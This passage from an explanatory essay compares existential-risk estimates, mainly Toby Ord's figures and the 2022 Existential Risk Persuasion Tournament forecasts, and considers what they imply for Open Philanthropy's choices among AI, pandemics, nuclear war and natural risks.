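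Open Philanthropy had good reason to doubt that a model would settle much. In an early post, it described a simple model of whether faster progress in AI would make the world safer. If advanced AI arrives sooner and the world survives it, people may spend less time exposed to other dangers. When the model used figures from a 2008 survey of participants at a conference on catastrophic risk, the result was that faster progress could easily reduce the total risk, but changing some very uncertain inputs reversed that result.

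Suppose, as an invented example, that the other dangers add up to 0.1 per cent a year and that advanced AI would end them. Getting it ten years earlier would avoid about one percentage point of risk. Hurrying would be worthwhile only if it added less than that to the risk from AI itself, and the model provides no way to tell whether it would.

A model can still show which disagreements matter. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay addressed to Open Philanthropy, used a model to estimate a 12 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe related to advanced AI. About half of that risk came from losing control of an AI system and half from other causes, such as AI making other risks worse. The essay therefore urged Open Philanthropy to broaden its work. GiveWell had already guessed in 2015, without a model, that misuse might matter as much as loss of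 control.

Donors can also go wrong by simply picking the risk with the highest estimate. Suppose ten risks each have a true probability of 1 per cent, but each estimate could be up to ten times too high or too low. The highest estimate will probably be several times too high, and the donor will choose that risk because of the error. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and it is worst for risks with the least evidence. Berger's 1 per cent test has the same weakness. A forum post of June 2026 discussed whether the curse had made the top estimates of existential risk 50,000 times too high.

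### Toby Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how likely various risks were to cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. By this he meant extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. He put the total at 1 in 6. In an interview, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, went through his figures:

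| Risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |

Ord based his figure for AI on about a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. He considered engineered pandemics over 300 times as dangerous as natural ones because viruses evolve to spread, which seldom requires killing everyone they infect, while someone designing a weapon might intend to kill them all.

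He presented the figures as his own judgements and did not claim that readers had to accept them given his evidence. He also assumed that people would respond to the dangers. If he had assumed that the world would mostly keep ignoring them, he would have put the total at about 1 in 3.

Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* called this surprisingly precise for the subject and warned that readers might rely too heavily on his numbers. It also described the scope of "unaligned AI" as unclear. Ord mostly discussed AI systems seizing control, but he also mentioned deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power. If his 1 in 10 estimate for unaligned AI left out misuse and gradual handover, his estimate of the total danger from AI would be higher.

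His estimates strongly support Open Philanthropy's two choices, but he was not an independent judge, since he had helped found the effective altruism movement.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute brought in people with a wider range of views for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast catastrophic risks from June to October 2022. Some were experts on the risks, and the others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

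Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. They could win prizes for persuasive explanations. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored better if they were right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. AI specialists put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe at 12 per cent and extinction at 3 per cent, while superforecasters gave 2.13 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

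The next table compares the superforecasters' median answers with Ord's. His figures cover a slightly longer period and include disasters other than extinction, so they should be somewhat higher.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Existential catastrophe within 100 years, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
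| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |

Ord and the superforecasters nearly agreed about the risks from nuclear war and natural disasters, but his estimate was about 26 times theirs for AI and about 330 times theirs for engineered pandemics. The pandemic forecasts deserve less weight because the institute asked about pathogens only in a single survey after the tournament. It limited the questions this way because its funders feared that discussing the subject could spread dangerous information.

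Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The blog Astral Codex Ten observed that the tournament had set out to produce a consensus.

On AI, the sceptics argued that killing almost everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and pose no threat to a machine. Others replied that an advanced AI might invent weapons nobody had thought of and might need to succeed only once. The groups also disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive, but this explains only part of the gap between their estimates. When participants in a later survey assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent.

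Karger and colleagues suggested that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because nobody would soon prove them wrong about 2100. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. This fits the explanation, but someone who expected AI to become dangerous only decades later would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years.

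Participants who commented on the results gave more practical reasons, such as slow written exchanges, hastily written notes and large teams of mostly anonymous people. Another commenter pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The expert figures therefore partly share the weakness that Berger noticed in 2014.

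The wording of a question can change the answer. In a survey of the public, estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than in percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because experts had usually formed an opinion beforehand and superforecasters were used to probabilities.

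### How the forecasts have held up

The tournament's AI estimates date from October 2022, and AI has since advanced much faster than either group expected. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. For that result and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

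This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' doubts about how quickly AI would develop, but it is weaker evidence about whether advanced AI will be dangerous. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. They did worse than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, and both overestimated progress in clean energy. The institute also found no significant link between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

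That result weakens one argument for the lower figures. In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Hadshar noted that this might show better judgement, but might only show that superforecasters knew one another's views well.

The next large set of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

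### Which 2014 judgements the estimates support

Later estimates give the most support to Berger's low ranking of natural risks. Ord and the superforecasters both put these risks well below those from AI and nuclear war. Ord also supported Berger's suspicion that comets deserved another look. He thought comets about 10 kilometres wide were roughly as likely to hit the Earth as asteroids of that size, and much harder to detect or deflect.

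Whether AI and pandemics pass Berger's 1 per cent test depends on how severe the disaster is. The superforecasters gave each about a 2 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, but put the chance of either causing extinction well below 1 per cent. Ord and the AI specialists gave AI more than a 1 per cent chance of causing even the worst outcomes.

The decision to rank biosecurity above nuclear war remains disputed. Ord considered engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. The superforecasters thought a nuclear war was about twice as likely as a pandemic to cause a catastrophe and about six times as likely to cause extinction. Ord's figure for nuclear war may also understate the case for working on it, because he thought wars between great powers added more than one percentage point to total existential risk by making other disasters more likely.

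If the superforecasters are right, Open Philanthropy's choice depends mainly on other donors' spending. The tournament's participants thought such spending mattered. Hadshar and the institute compared how participants would divide an extra $10,000 between the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as one caused by AI. But when the survey after the tournament asked participants to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war. Their answers support Karnofsky's early enthusiasm for AI and show why Open Philanthropy could not have chosen its causes from a table of probabilities alone.

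The estimates give the least information about two of the smaller fields, solar geoengineering and nanotechnology. Ord gave no separate figure for solar geoengineering, Berger's second choice, and the tournament's main risk forecasts don't include it either. Ord included nanotechnology in a group of five other risks from human activity and gave the group a combined chance of 1 in 50. The average for each risk in the group is four times his figure for nuclear war, but he did not say how much of the total came from nanotechnology.
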